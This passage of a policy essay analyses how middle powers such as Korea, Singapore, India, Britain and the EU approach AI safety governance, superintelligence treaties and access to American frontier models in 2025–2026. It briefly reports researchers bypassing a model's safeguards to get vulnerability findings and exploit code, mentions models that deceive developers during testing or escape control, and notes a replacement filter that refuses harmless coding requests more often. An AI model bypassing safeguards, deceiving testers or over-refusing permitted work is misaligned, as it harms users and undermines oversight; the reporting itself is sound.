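Korea's own models give it a kind of independence that Singapore and India largely lack. In August 2026 the government announced that three teams, from Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, would advance to the next stage of a national program. The program's best model scored 47 on an international index, 16 points behind the leading model, down from a gap of 19 points at the previous stage. OhmyNews' *Independent AI Models Secure a Place in the Top Three* reports that Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung justified the expense partly by pointing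 to other countries' export controls. A Korean institute can demand far more from a developer that depends on Korean public money. Domestic models do not help the institute examine American ones, but they would make losing access to American models less damaging.

Korea is also a military ally of the United States, which could limit its independence. Segye Ilbo's *'AI Slowdown' Complicates Korea's Calculations* suggests that Washington may ask its allies to act together on AI safety, as it did on chip exports. Korean companies that sell to China would then face a difficult choice. Singapore avoids some of this pressure because its main contribution is a meeting place, which both sides can use without accepting rules. India has tried to avoid committing itself. S. Krishnan, the top official in the technology ministry, has warned that foreign proprietary models could learn from Indian data.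 He wants more use of open-weight models that can run inside the country, although they would still need imported chips.

### Investment and safety

These governments may care more about investment and adoption than about frontier safety. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry, according to IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. The state therefore has a financial interest in a company whose models its institute helps to evaluate. Korea's fines are too small to matter much to a large developer, and India's summit covered safety under one of its seven themes.

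Singapore's government argues that safety makes adoption possible. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, compared AI with civil aviation in The Straits Times article *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Thousands of standards govern how companies build aircraft, train crews and run airports, and without them neither passengers nor crew would board. The 2026 Singapore Consensus similarly names doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a main obstacle to their use. In Korea, Choi Jeong-ju, who heads an AI laboratory at the software company Konan Technology, told Segye Ilbo that customers may start to demand independent verification, and that Korean companies could then compete on how well they test. Others in the industry feared that safety standards written by the big American developers would shut smaller companies out.

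Teo's argument is convincing for harms that fall on the customer. A bank that loses its clients' data to a careless agent will stop using the agent, so the developer, the bank and the government all want better tests. The joint study by the Korean and Singaporean institutes examined this problem. Much of what the three countries did in these two years, from multilingual tests to accredited testers, also addressed harms of this kind.

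The argument that safety helps adoption is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the customer. A bank in Singapore can be satisfied with a model that would also help someone elsewhere make a pathogen, and a model that deceives its developer during testing may still write excellent code. Customers have little reason to refuse such products, and a government that mainly wants adoption has little reason to require them to. For this reason, aviation regulators can ground an aircraft that passengers would still board. Of the three countries, only South Korea has given a minister a comparable power, and he cannot use it before 2027.

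## The dispute over what middle powers can achieve, early 2026

On January 20, 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should stop negotiating individually with great powers. He warned that a country negotiating alone with a hegemon does so "from weakness", according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. He said middle powers could compete for favor or "combine to create a third path with impact". The Toda Peace Institute's *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted* (2026) objected that Carney idealized the American-led order that he said was ending.

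AI safety advocates were arguing over whether middle powers should try to stop dangerous AI development or adapt to it. By December 2025, ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI safety company, had published a plan for middle powers to stop the most dangerous AI development anywhere, including in the United States. In January 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, replied in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that such efforts were hopeless and harmful. He wanted advocates to help middle powers live with AI systems whose development these countries could not control.

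### A coalition against superintelligence

The ControlAI and Conjecture plan, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, concerns superintelligence, or AI that would greatly outperform people at almost all valuable work. A middle power cannot build such a system itself or persuade a superpower to stop. It can ally with a superpower and hope that whoever wins the race to build superintelligence respects its sovereignty, a bet the plan calls the "Vassal's Wager". The ally loses this bet if the winner turns on it or if nobody can control the system. ControlAI and Conjecture conclude that most middle powers would do better to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

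The proposed treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, no member would have to confront a superpower. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. A country could avoid the restrictions by joining an inspection system meant to verify that nobody was building superintelligence.

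The treaty would also define red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as they would an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. Members would impose each penalty jointly, so that outsiders could predict the response and no single member would suffer all the retaliation.

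ControlAI and Conjecture expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually, one superpower might join in order to isolate the other.

The population threshold is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce close to 30% of world output at market exchange rates, but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries to meet the population threshold. The EU and India could just about meet both thresholds alone, but India has avoided committing to either side and depends on imported chips.

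The plan also assumes that governments take the risk of extinction seriously enough to accept a trade war, and that they stay united if Washington offers one of them a separate deal. The weakest assumption may be about timing. ControlAI and Conjecture acknowledge that a superpower close to superintelligence might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and that even full isolation might then fail to stop it. The coalition therefore has to act early, when its members have the least evidence that the danger justifies the cost.

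### Treaties and red lines

Other proposals start with the superpowers. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the institute's polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

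The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, drafted a treaty the next month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the United States and China as essential parties because they host most frontier development. Together, the two countries could bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work. ControlAI and Conjecture designed their coalition to complement a treaty like this one by creating pressure to accept its inspections.

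MIRI has argued that a treaty could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. Middle powers control some of these, but American companies design most of the leading AI chips and run the largest clouds, so a coalition without the United States would start with serious gaps in chips and cloud computing.

Leicht doubts that Washington would accept even an equal slowdown. In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he argued that the lead in frontier AI is one of the few clear US advantages over China. If both countries slowed frontier development, China could use the time to improve its chip industry and spread existing AI through its economy. A fair deal would therefore have to limit those activities too, which would be much harder to verify than the size of a training run. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*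 applies game theory to the same problem and argues that self-interest could lead states toward a moratorium. The two positions differ mainly over how governments weigh a shared catastrophe against losing ground to a rival.

Supporters of "red lines" at the United Nations want governments to agree on things AI must never do. According to Leicht, their main argument is that the lines would give governments a framework to use once the public demanded action. He replies that many powerful decision-makers have never heard of the campaign, and that the UN cannot act on an issue against the will of a major power.

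National law provides little basis for such lines. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that existing prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on producing sexual images of children is an example of the first kind, while a ban on releasing a model that can copy itself to other computers would be an example of the second. Preventing most of the dangers that concern safety advocates requires the second kind, because by the time someone has misused the model, the harm has happened.

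### What each kind of pressure would cost

Market access is the only source of pressure that an allied government has already written into binding law for frontier models. In the EU's case, using it hurts European customers if a developer delays or withholds a product, and European exporters if Washington retaliates. The import restrictions in the ControlAI and Conjecture plan would do far more harm. A hospital in Seoul or an engineering firm in Stuttgart that had built its work around an American model would lose access to that model because of a dispute over research in California.

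Chip-making equipment seems to give middle powers more leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and companies in Japan and South Korea supply other equipment and memory. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, chipmakers could not expand their most advanced production. But machines already in factories would keep running for a while, and the first companies hurt would include ASML and Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers. American developers would be affected later, by a shortage of new chips.

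In mid-2025, Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, called such controls an appealing "desperation move" for a country that had missed the benefits of AI. He later said using this leverage would be economically suicidal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he saw a more limited use for it. Allies could supply equipment to the United States on condition that they could buy some of the finished chips, and in an extreme case could threaten to sell to China instead.

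American law would be an obstacle to that threat. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that US export rules apply to some semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology. Governments have already used the Dutch and Japanese bottlenecks for political ends, but mostly American ones. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China against their will, although both still resist parts of those controls.

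Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United States could retaliate outside AI by imposing tariffs on unrelated goods or reducing intelligence sharing, including on Ukraine. A better AI policy would not protect Europe against that, because its vulnerability comes from depending on the United States for security.

Collective diplomacy requires far fewer resources, since a joint statement or a shared request for test results takes only officials' time and some goodwill. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers must now build international safety frameworks because the superpowers have put their own interests first, and that they must work closely with Silicon Valley to do so. Success then depends on the consent of the companies the frameworks are meant to cover.

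The bigger difficulty is getting these governments to want the same thing. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* says there is no "Middle Powers Movement", only states whose interests sometimes overlap and sometimes conflict. For example, Canada's new AI strategy under Carney names the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan and several European countries as partners, according to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026). Those countries may all want data centers and investment, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing on when to embargo the United States.

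### Leicht's case

Leicht objects to ordinary regulation as well as to embargoes. The EU's rules formally govern entry to its market, but because of the Brussels effect, a rule strict enough to matter changes how an American company develops AI in America. He thinks Washington will treat such a rule as regulation of American AI development.

Leicht argues that such rules work best when few politicians are paying attention. Officials agree on the details, companies build compliance departments, and by the time anyone objects the law is hard to remove. He considers the GDPR perhaps this method's main success, but AI is now too prominent for the method to work. He expects developers to ask the US administration for help whenever a European demand becomes a real burden, and he doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome foreign rules either.

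He thinks the attempt also does damage. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge that they want to import European regulation. He argues that safety groups have made even modest treaties harder to get by saying openly that they hoped to constrain the United States from outside. At home, they ask governments to use scarce influence with Washington to secure a benefit for the whole world. Some have been reluctant to support European data centers or frontier models because another developer might intensify the race, so opponents can easily portray them as working against their own country.

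Leicht would focus on four things. Middle powers should prepare for misuse, since criminals and terrorists may target rich populations whose governments have been slow to adopt defenses. They should protect their economies, because the United States can tax its AI companies to support displaced workers and a middle power mostly cannot. They should try to prevent uneven access to AI from causing wars. And they need national AI strategies that connect these problems. European rearmament budgets could pay for some defensive technology if advocates presented the technology as a national interest.

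He does not want every group to change course. Organizations with well-known positions might keep them, partly so that new organizations could disagree in public. He asks funders and fellowship programs to support the new work. He also allows that middle powers might one day influence AI development after all, if they become strong by pursuing their own interests.

### How well his premises hold up

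Leicht concedes that the code's Safety and Security chapter is "a very effective implementation tool" and that the AI Act's general weaknesses apply least to its rules on general-purpose models. But he doubts whether the Commission could enforce those rules against American opposition. Nobody could know in January 2026, because the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August.

The evidence available then was mildly against Leicht's prediction. The Commission had published the code despite American objections, and most of the large American developers had signed it. But signing had required fairly little of them. The prediction concerns a demand that a developer would accept large losses to avoid, and Europe had not yet made one.

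He also asks what the code adds to SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, given the effort that went into the code. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, two months after the code, so the code's drafters could not have relied on it. The two also differ in content. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and bases its duties on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", categories with no direct counterpart in European law. The EU threshold is a tenth as high, and the code requires a detailed report to the regulator on each model. Leicht's question is fair for a funder choosing what to support next, but it is a weaker criticism of the work done in 2024 and 2025.

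Leicht's claim about harm in the United States is harder to assess because he cites no survey or legislative vote that shows it. Vance's complaints in Paris were about the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, neither of which is an AI safety law. American hostility to European technology rules would probably have existed without safety advocates, though the advocates may still have suffered from being associated with those rules. Leicht himself says the worst damage, a perception that the movement wants to get around American voters, had not yet spread.

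Experienced staff do face the trade-off Leicht describes, but it is less strict than he suggests. GovAI and CFG had both combined support for the EU code with work on economic or industrial policy. Leicht acknowledges that some European groups were already doing the work he recommends, though he says they often did it quietly to protect their reputations.

Leicht's alternative also covers only some of the risks. Better hospital security and vaccine production would help against cyberattacks and biological weapons, whoever built the model, but would do little about a system that its developer could no longer control. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger could fully share his pessimism and still prefer a small chance of influencing development. Someone more worried about misuse or unemployment has much less reason to pursue that chance.

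### Replies to Leicht

A Canadian reader responded sympathetically to Leicht's essay in *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with safety advocates. The reader had struggled to see any way to contribute except through a highly competitive job at an American organization, and thought the essay offered a role that matched Canada's actual influence. This is one person's experience, but it supports Leicht's claim that existing career paths discourage people from working on their own countries' policies.

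Schwab and colleagues responded more substantially in August 2026, arguing that nobody could yet judge the skeptical case because existing surveys listed countries' AI policies without recording what duties those policies imposed or on whom. They therefore examined individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU.

Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Most duties fell on businesses that use AI. Four in five of the responsible agencies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

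These results partly support Leicht. Apart from the EU, middle powers had barely tried to bind frontier developers, and their existing rules mostly covered deployment, which he recommends regulating. But the absence of binding laws is not evidence that they would fail. Schwab and colleagues think countries can close many of the gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

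They also question defining middle powers narrowly as rich countries. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties on AI providers that are among the most demanding in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Leicht's advice to use strong national institutions and defense budgets fits Germany or South Korea much better than Kenya.

### Building capacity or buying access

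Many who share Leicht's interest in national strength disagree about what it requires. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argued in February for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. The term covers efforts ranging from training a model in the national language to building a rival to OpenAI.

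Brookings argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each are unlikely to change the strategic balance, and that even a coalition could not match the superpowers' spending. Depending on the United States is also risky, as allies saw in June 2026 when an American export directive led Anthropic to suspend two models.

Pooling resources is the obvious response. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for a partnership that would preserve its members' sovereignty and give them more weight in AI governance. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that a full-scale coalition would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips. His ideal members are the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. The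 yearly cost would be around 0.4% of their combined annual output.

Money may therefore be a smaller obstacle than trust. Members would have to pay at the start, with no right to withdraw their money. Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer to protect their own arrangements with Washington. The project would also need American chips and, at first, American coding tools, and the United States could cut off both. Leicht expected the price to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay. He thought the project was the only way to be certain of frontier access, but he was "not sold" on attempting it yet.

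A European or allied frontier laboratory could create a different problem for safety by making restraint harder to negotiate. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could build a system of restraint around an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. A new laboratory might give middle powers a place in those negotiations, but more centers of frontier development would also mean more parties to satisfy.

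Leicht prefers an exchange he calls "compute-for-access". A country lets an American developer build a large data center quickly, perhaps a gigawatt within two years. In return, the developer promises to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He would have countries sign with companies rather than the US government, which had brought food standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. The developer would then have its own reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. But companies can back out too, and his examples include OpenAI's retreat from planned data centers in Britain and, in part, from one in Norway. Hosting a data center also does not by itself make the models it runs safer.

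Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that middle powers seek access to AI and also make demands about how it is developed. Like Leicht, it advises against trying to catch up with the United States and recommends focusing on factories, robots and semiconductors, which become more valuable as AI improves. It also says middle powers should insist that any American superintelligence refuse to crush them. They could start by demanding to see the written rules that govern the behavior of AI systems in the US government, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. These are much smaller demands than a halt to development, but somebody would still have to verify that the system followed the rules.

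Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also considers full independence unattainable and recommends small partnerships built on complementary strengths. For example, Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands could share research, memory chips and lithography without agreeing on a foreign policy. Such a group would be easier to hold together than a coalition with 20% of the world's people, but it would have much less power to restrain others.

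### What would count as evidence

Several of the disputed claims are about facts, and events could support or weaken them:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington will protect developers from costly foreign safety rules | The EU drops a demand after American threats | A developer changes a model to meet the demand, and the EU keeps it in force |
| Foreign pressure hurts safety advocates in the US | Americans support a rule less when they learn that Europe has it | Knowing about the European rule makes no difference |
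| Middle powers can act together under pressure | Members keep a joint measure after Washington offers one of them an exemption | Members leave for separate deals |
| Chip equipment gives allies leverage over AI | A threat to limit supply wins access or a safety concession | Allies withdraw the threat after retaliation |
| Resilience is an easier goal than influence over developers | Advocates win funding for defenses, and those defenses stop attacks | Governments ignore this advice too |
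| Data centers secure access to models | A developer keeps its promise during a dispute with Washington | The host country loses access anyway |

One case would rarely be enough to show that an American threat made the EU soften a rule, because the EU might also have been listening to European companies, as it was during the drafting of the code. Researchers could test the second claim more cleanly with a survey that gave the same proposal to two groups of Americans and mentioned Europe to only one.

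The likelihood of extinction is also a factual question, but there may be no decisive evidence before it is too late to act. The rest of the disagreement is about obligation. ControlAI and Conjecture ask middle powers to risk their prosperity to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including their own citizens. Leicht replies that even if preventing it is in the national interest, as safety advocates say, nobody has made much progress in persuading a government of that.

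## Allied access to American models, April to July 2026

Leicht and Forethought both advised middle powers to secure access to the best American models. Two events in 2026 limited that access. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it only to organizations it chose. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two newer Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

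### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counted 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organizations that Anthropic did not name. US government agencies also had access, and AISI had the model for safety testing.

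No law entitled anyone to Mythos, so Anthropic decided who got it and when, though the US government also influenced access. In mid-April, Anthropic's head for Britain and northern Europe said that British financial institutions would receive the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Around the end of the month, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to security concerns and a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic was later able to expand the program, adding another 150 companies in 15 countries in early June. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, as ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*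 reported.

The EU waited much longer than Britain for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. By May the European Commission had been asking for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the AI Office would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on May 28 to ask for the model in person.

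That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. ENISA would have been the first EU agency with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The offer did not include the AI Office. ENISA could have used Mythos to look for weaknesses in European networks, but that is a different job from judging whether Anthropic had managed the model's risks properly.

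*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, which suggests why a developer might prefer to deal with ENISA. OpenAI nevertheless shared its own restricted cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office in May, while Anthropic was still refusing to give the EU access to Mythos, a similar product. The EU could not yet compel either company to provide access.

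### Britain's offer to France, Germany and Canada

Britain tried to turn its early access into diplomatic influence. On April 28, two weeks after AISI published its assessment, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers, including France, Germany and Canada. She said many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to ARY News, and promised guidance on evaluating models at the next meeting of the AI institutes in July. The Network's best-practice document from Seoul appears to be the result.

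The offer was useful because few governments had staff who could run a test like AISI's. Germany had the most to gain in one respect, since it was represented in the Network only through the EU, while France and Canada had their own institutes. But Kendall could offer only Britain's experience, so a German team that learned to build a cyber range would still have needed Anthropic's permission to run Mythos on it.

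Kendall was careful to say that working with these countries would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. She had reason to be careful, since five American cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and other governments had become interested in AISI's advice because Britain had access to Mythos.

### The June executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let US agencies examine their most capable models early, for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The White House scrapped that draft in May after weeks of internal conflict, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Chatham House notes that some technology companies reportedly lobbied against the longer period.

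Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to work out the details. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

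Under the order, the 30 days of testing come before a model's release to trusted partners, which can be earlier than its public release. Press accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. The difference matters to allies. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1. US agencies could begin testing on August 2. If AISI were a trusted partner, it could begin on September 1 and would still have a month before the public release. Otherwise, it might have to wait until October 1 and test the publicly available product.

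The order does not mention allied governments or their institutes, so they are not excluded from the trusted partners but have no guaranteed place among them. The stated purpose of early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, which fits a foreign bank or power company better than a foreign testing institute. US officials would help choose any foreign partner. RUSI calls the arrangement a "preview before the preview" and contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to request documents and evaluate models. Nobody outside the US government can see the NSA's threshold, so an allied institute cannot tell in advance which models it may have to wait for.

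The order also gives a minor role to CAISI, AISI's usual American counterpart. The Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and consult, among others, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

Where Biden's 2023 order required reports, Trump's asks for the model itself, but a company can decline, and the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

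Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system on June 9, a week after the order. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. AISI was among the outside groups that tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

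At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

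The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and rules under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department probably used its power to inform a company by private letter that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad.

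The department's authority over a hosted model is doubtful. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites a Harvard Law Review analysis noting that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. SC Media UK reported that the company's developers in Canada had lost access to the models. The department withdrew the restriction a week after the lawsuit.

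The stated reason was national security, and the letter gave no details. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The method got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

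A senior White House official defended the controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser takes no position on whether the order was retaliation, but argues that the government had no standard procedure for checking Amazon's claim or choosing a proportionate response.

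The directive made no exception for allied governments. Anthropic said it covered AISI's British staff, who days earlier had been helping to find the weaknesses in Fable's safeguards that now worried the US government. They could presumably keep working on the older Mythos Preview. AISI was running Mythos 5 again by late July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident that took place then.

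The EU lost Anthropic's offer of access to Mythos before ENISA had received any access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. But on July 1 the Commission said that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

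### What allied leaders could do about it

Keir Starmer's government reportedly spent the weekend after the shutdown asking the White House to exempt Britain, and was told there was "zero chance". The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relies on an unnamed source for this, and the British government denied having asked. Britain received no exemption, although it had the best-funded testing institute of any ally and a signed memorandum with Anthropic. Chatham House had warned nine days before the directive that aligning with a superpower does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis.

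The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that week. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, they raised with Lutnick a scheme to let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron also discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and planned to press for European access. According to RUSI, the G7 meeting produced nothing conclusive.

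The shutdown also undercut a program Trump had ordered in July 2025 to assemble packages of American chips, tools and models for allies to buy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the program was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). An ally that bought such a package would have to consider that it could suddenly lose access to the models. Some governments and companies responded with plans for sovereign models. In August the British Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

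### How the suspension ended

The government relaxed the restriction in stages, starting on June 26, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on July 2 that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models while criticizing Europe for having no strong AI industry of its own.

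Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government in return for having the controls lifted, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

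Anthropic also promised to give US agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to lend them technical staff and computing power, and to show them its threat reports before publication. It made no equivalent promises to allied governments, though it hoped the US arrangement might become a template for international coordination.

In late June, OpenAI released its next models, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. No directive had been published, but outlets including the German broadcaster DW reported that the US government had requested the limit. After what had happened to Anthropic, developers had good reason to treat such a request almost as an order.

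### What kind of power Washington used

The June letter relied on a 2018 law, so the US government may already have had a working power to stop a frontier model at the end of 2024, at least for foreign users, although no government seemed to have one then. The US government could act within hours and without publishing its reasons. No allied government could have done the same to an American model, and none could reverse the US action.

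The power has limits. The letter applied only to foreigners, and the shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The letter came three days after the public release, so people could use Fable in the meantime. Such a letter would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because users can run their own copies. The letter also did not require Anthropic to stop developing more capable systems, although it kept the company's foreign staff away from two of them.

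The shutdown also hurt American customers, which gave the government a reason to end it quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and there would be much less domestic pressure to reverse it. SC Media UK reported that Fable's return depended on a new system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic's detailed account of the return does not mention one.

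Rasser proposes a permanent US agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers and a path toward mutual recognition with allies. Under mutual recognition, governments would accept one another's reviews, giving a body like AISI a formal role. That would require an act of Congress and an administration willing to share the decision.

### Did the order make the allies' task easier?

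The executive order can also be read as good news for allied governments. The law firm briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. This slightly overstates the change, since CAISI already had voluntary agreements with developers, but the order brought in the NSA and other agencies with far more resources. Chatham House initially listed the order among the "major developments on safety" of that spring.

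On this reading, allies no longer had to do safety work in place of the American government. If US agencies find a fault and the developer fixes it, users in Berlin and Toronto are safer too. The new filter on Fable 5 had this effect because it went to customers everywhere. Allied institutes could then concentrate on work the Americans were neglecting, such as testing in other languages or studying loss of control.

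This argument is strongest for products that developers sell worldwide with the same safeguards. It is weaker for restricted models such as Mythos, because an ally without access gets no protection from the model's filters and cannot use it to repair its own networks. The US results may also stay secret. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not provide for sending them to allied governments, which cannot use the findings in their planning if they never receive them. Chatham House had become more critical by July, arguing that restricting foreign institutes' access weakens the evidence and cooperation that everyone would need in a shared crisis.

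Later events mostly support the pessimists. The White House's September request put AISI behind US agencies in the queue, and Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to leave AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But AISI still had early access to GPT-6 Astra, so the return of American testing had not shut it out completely.

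## EU enforcement and its effect on American developers, from August 2026

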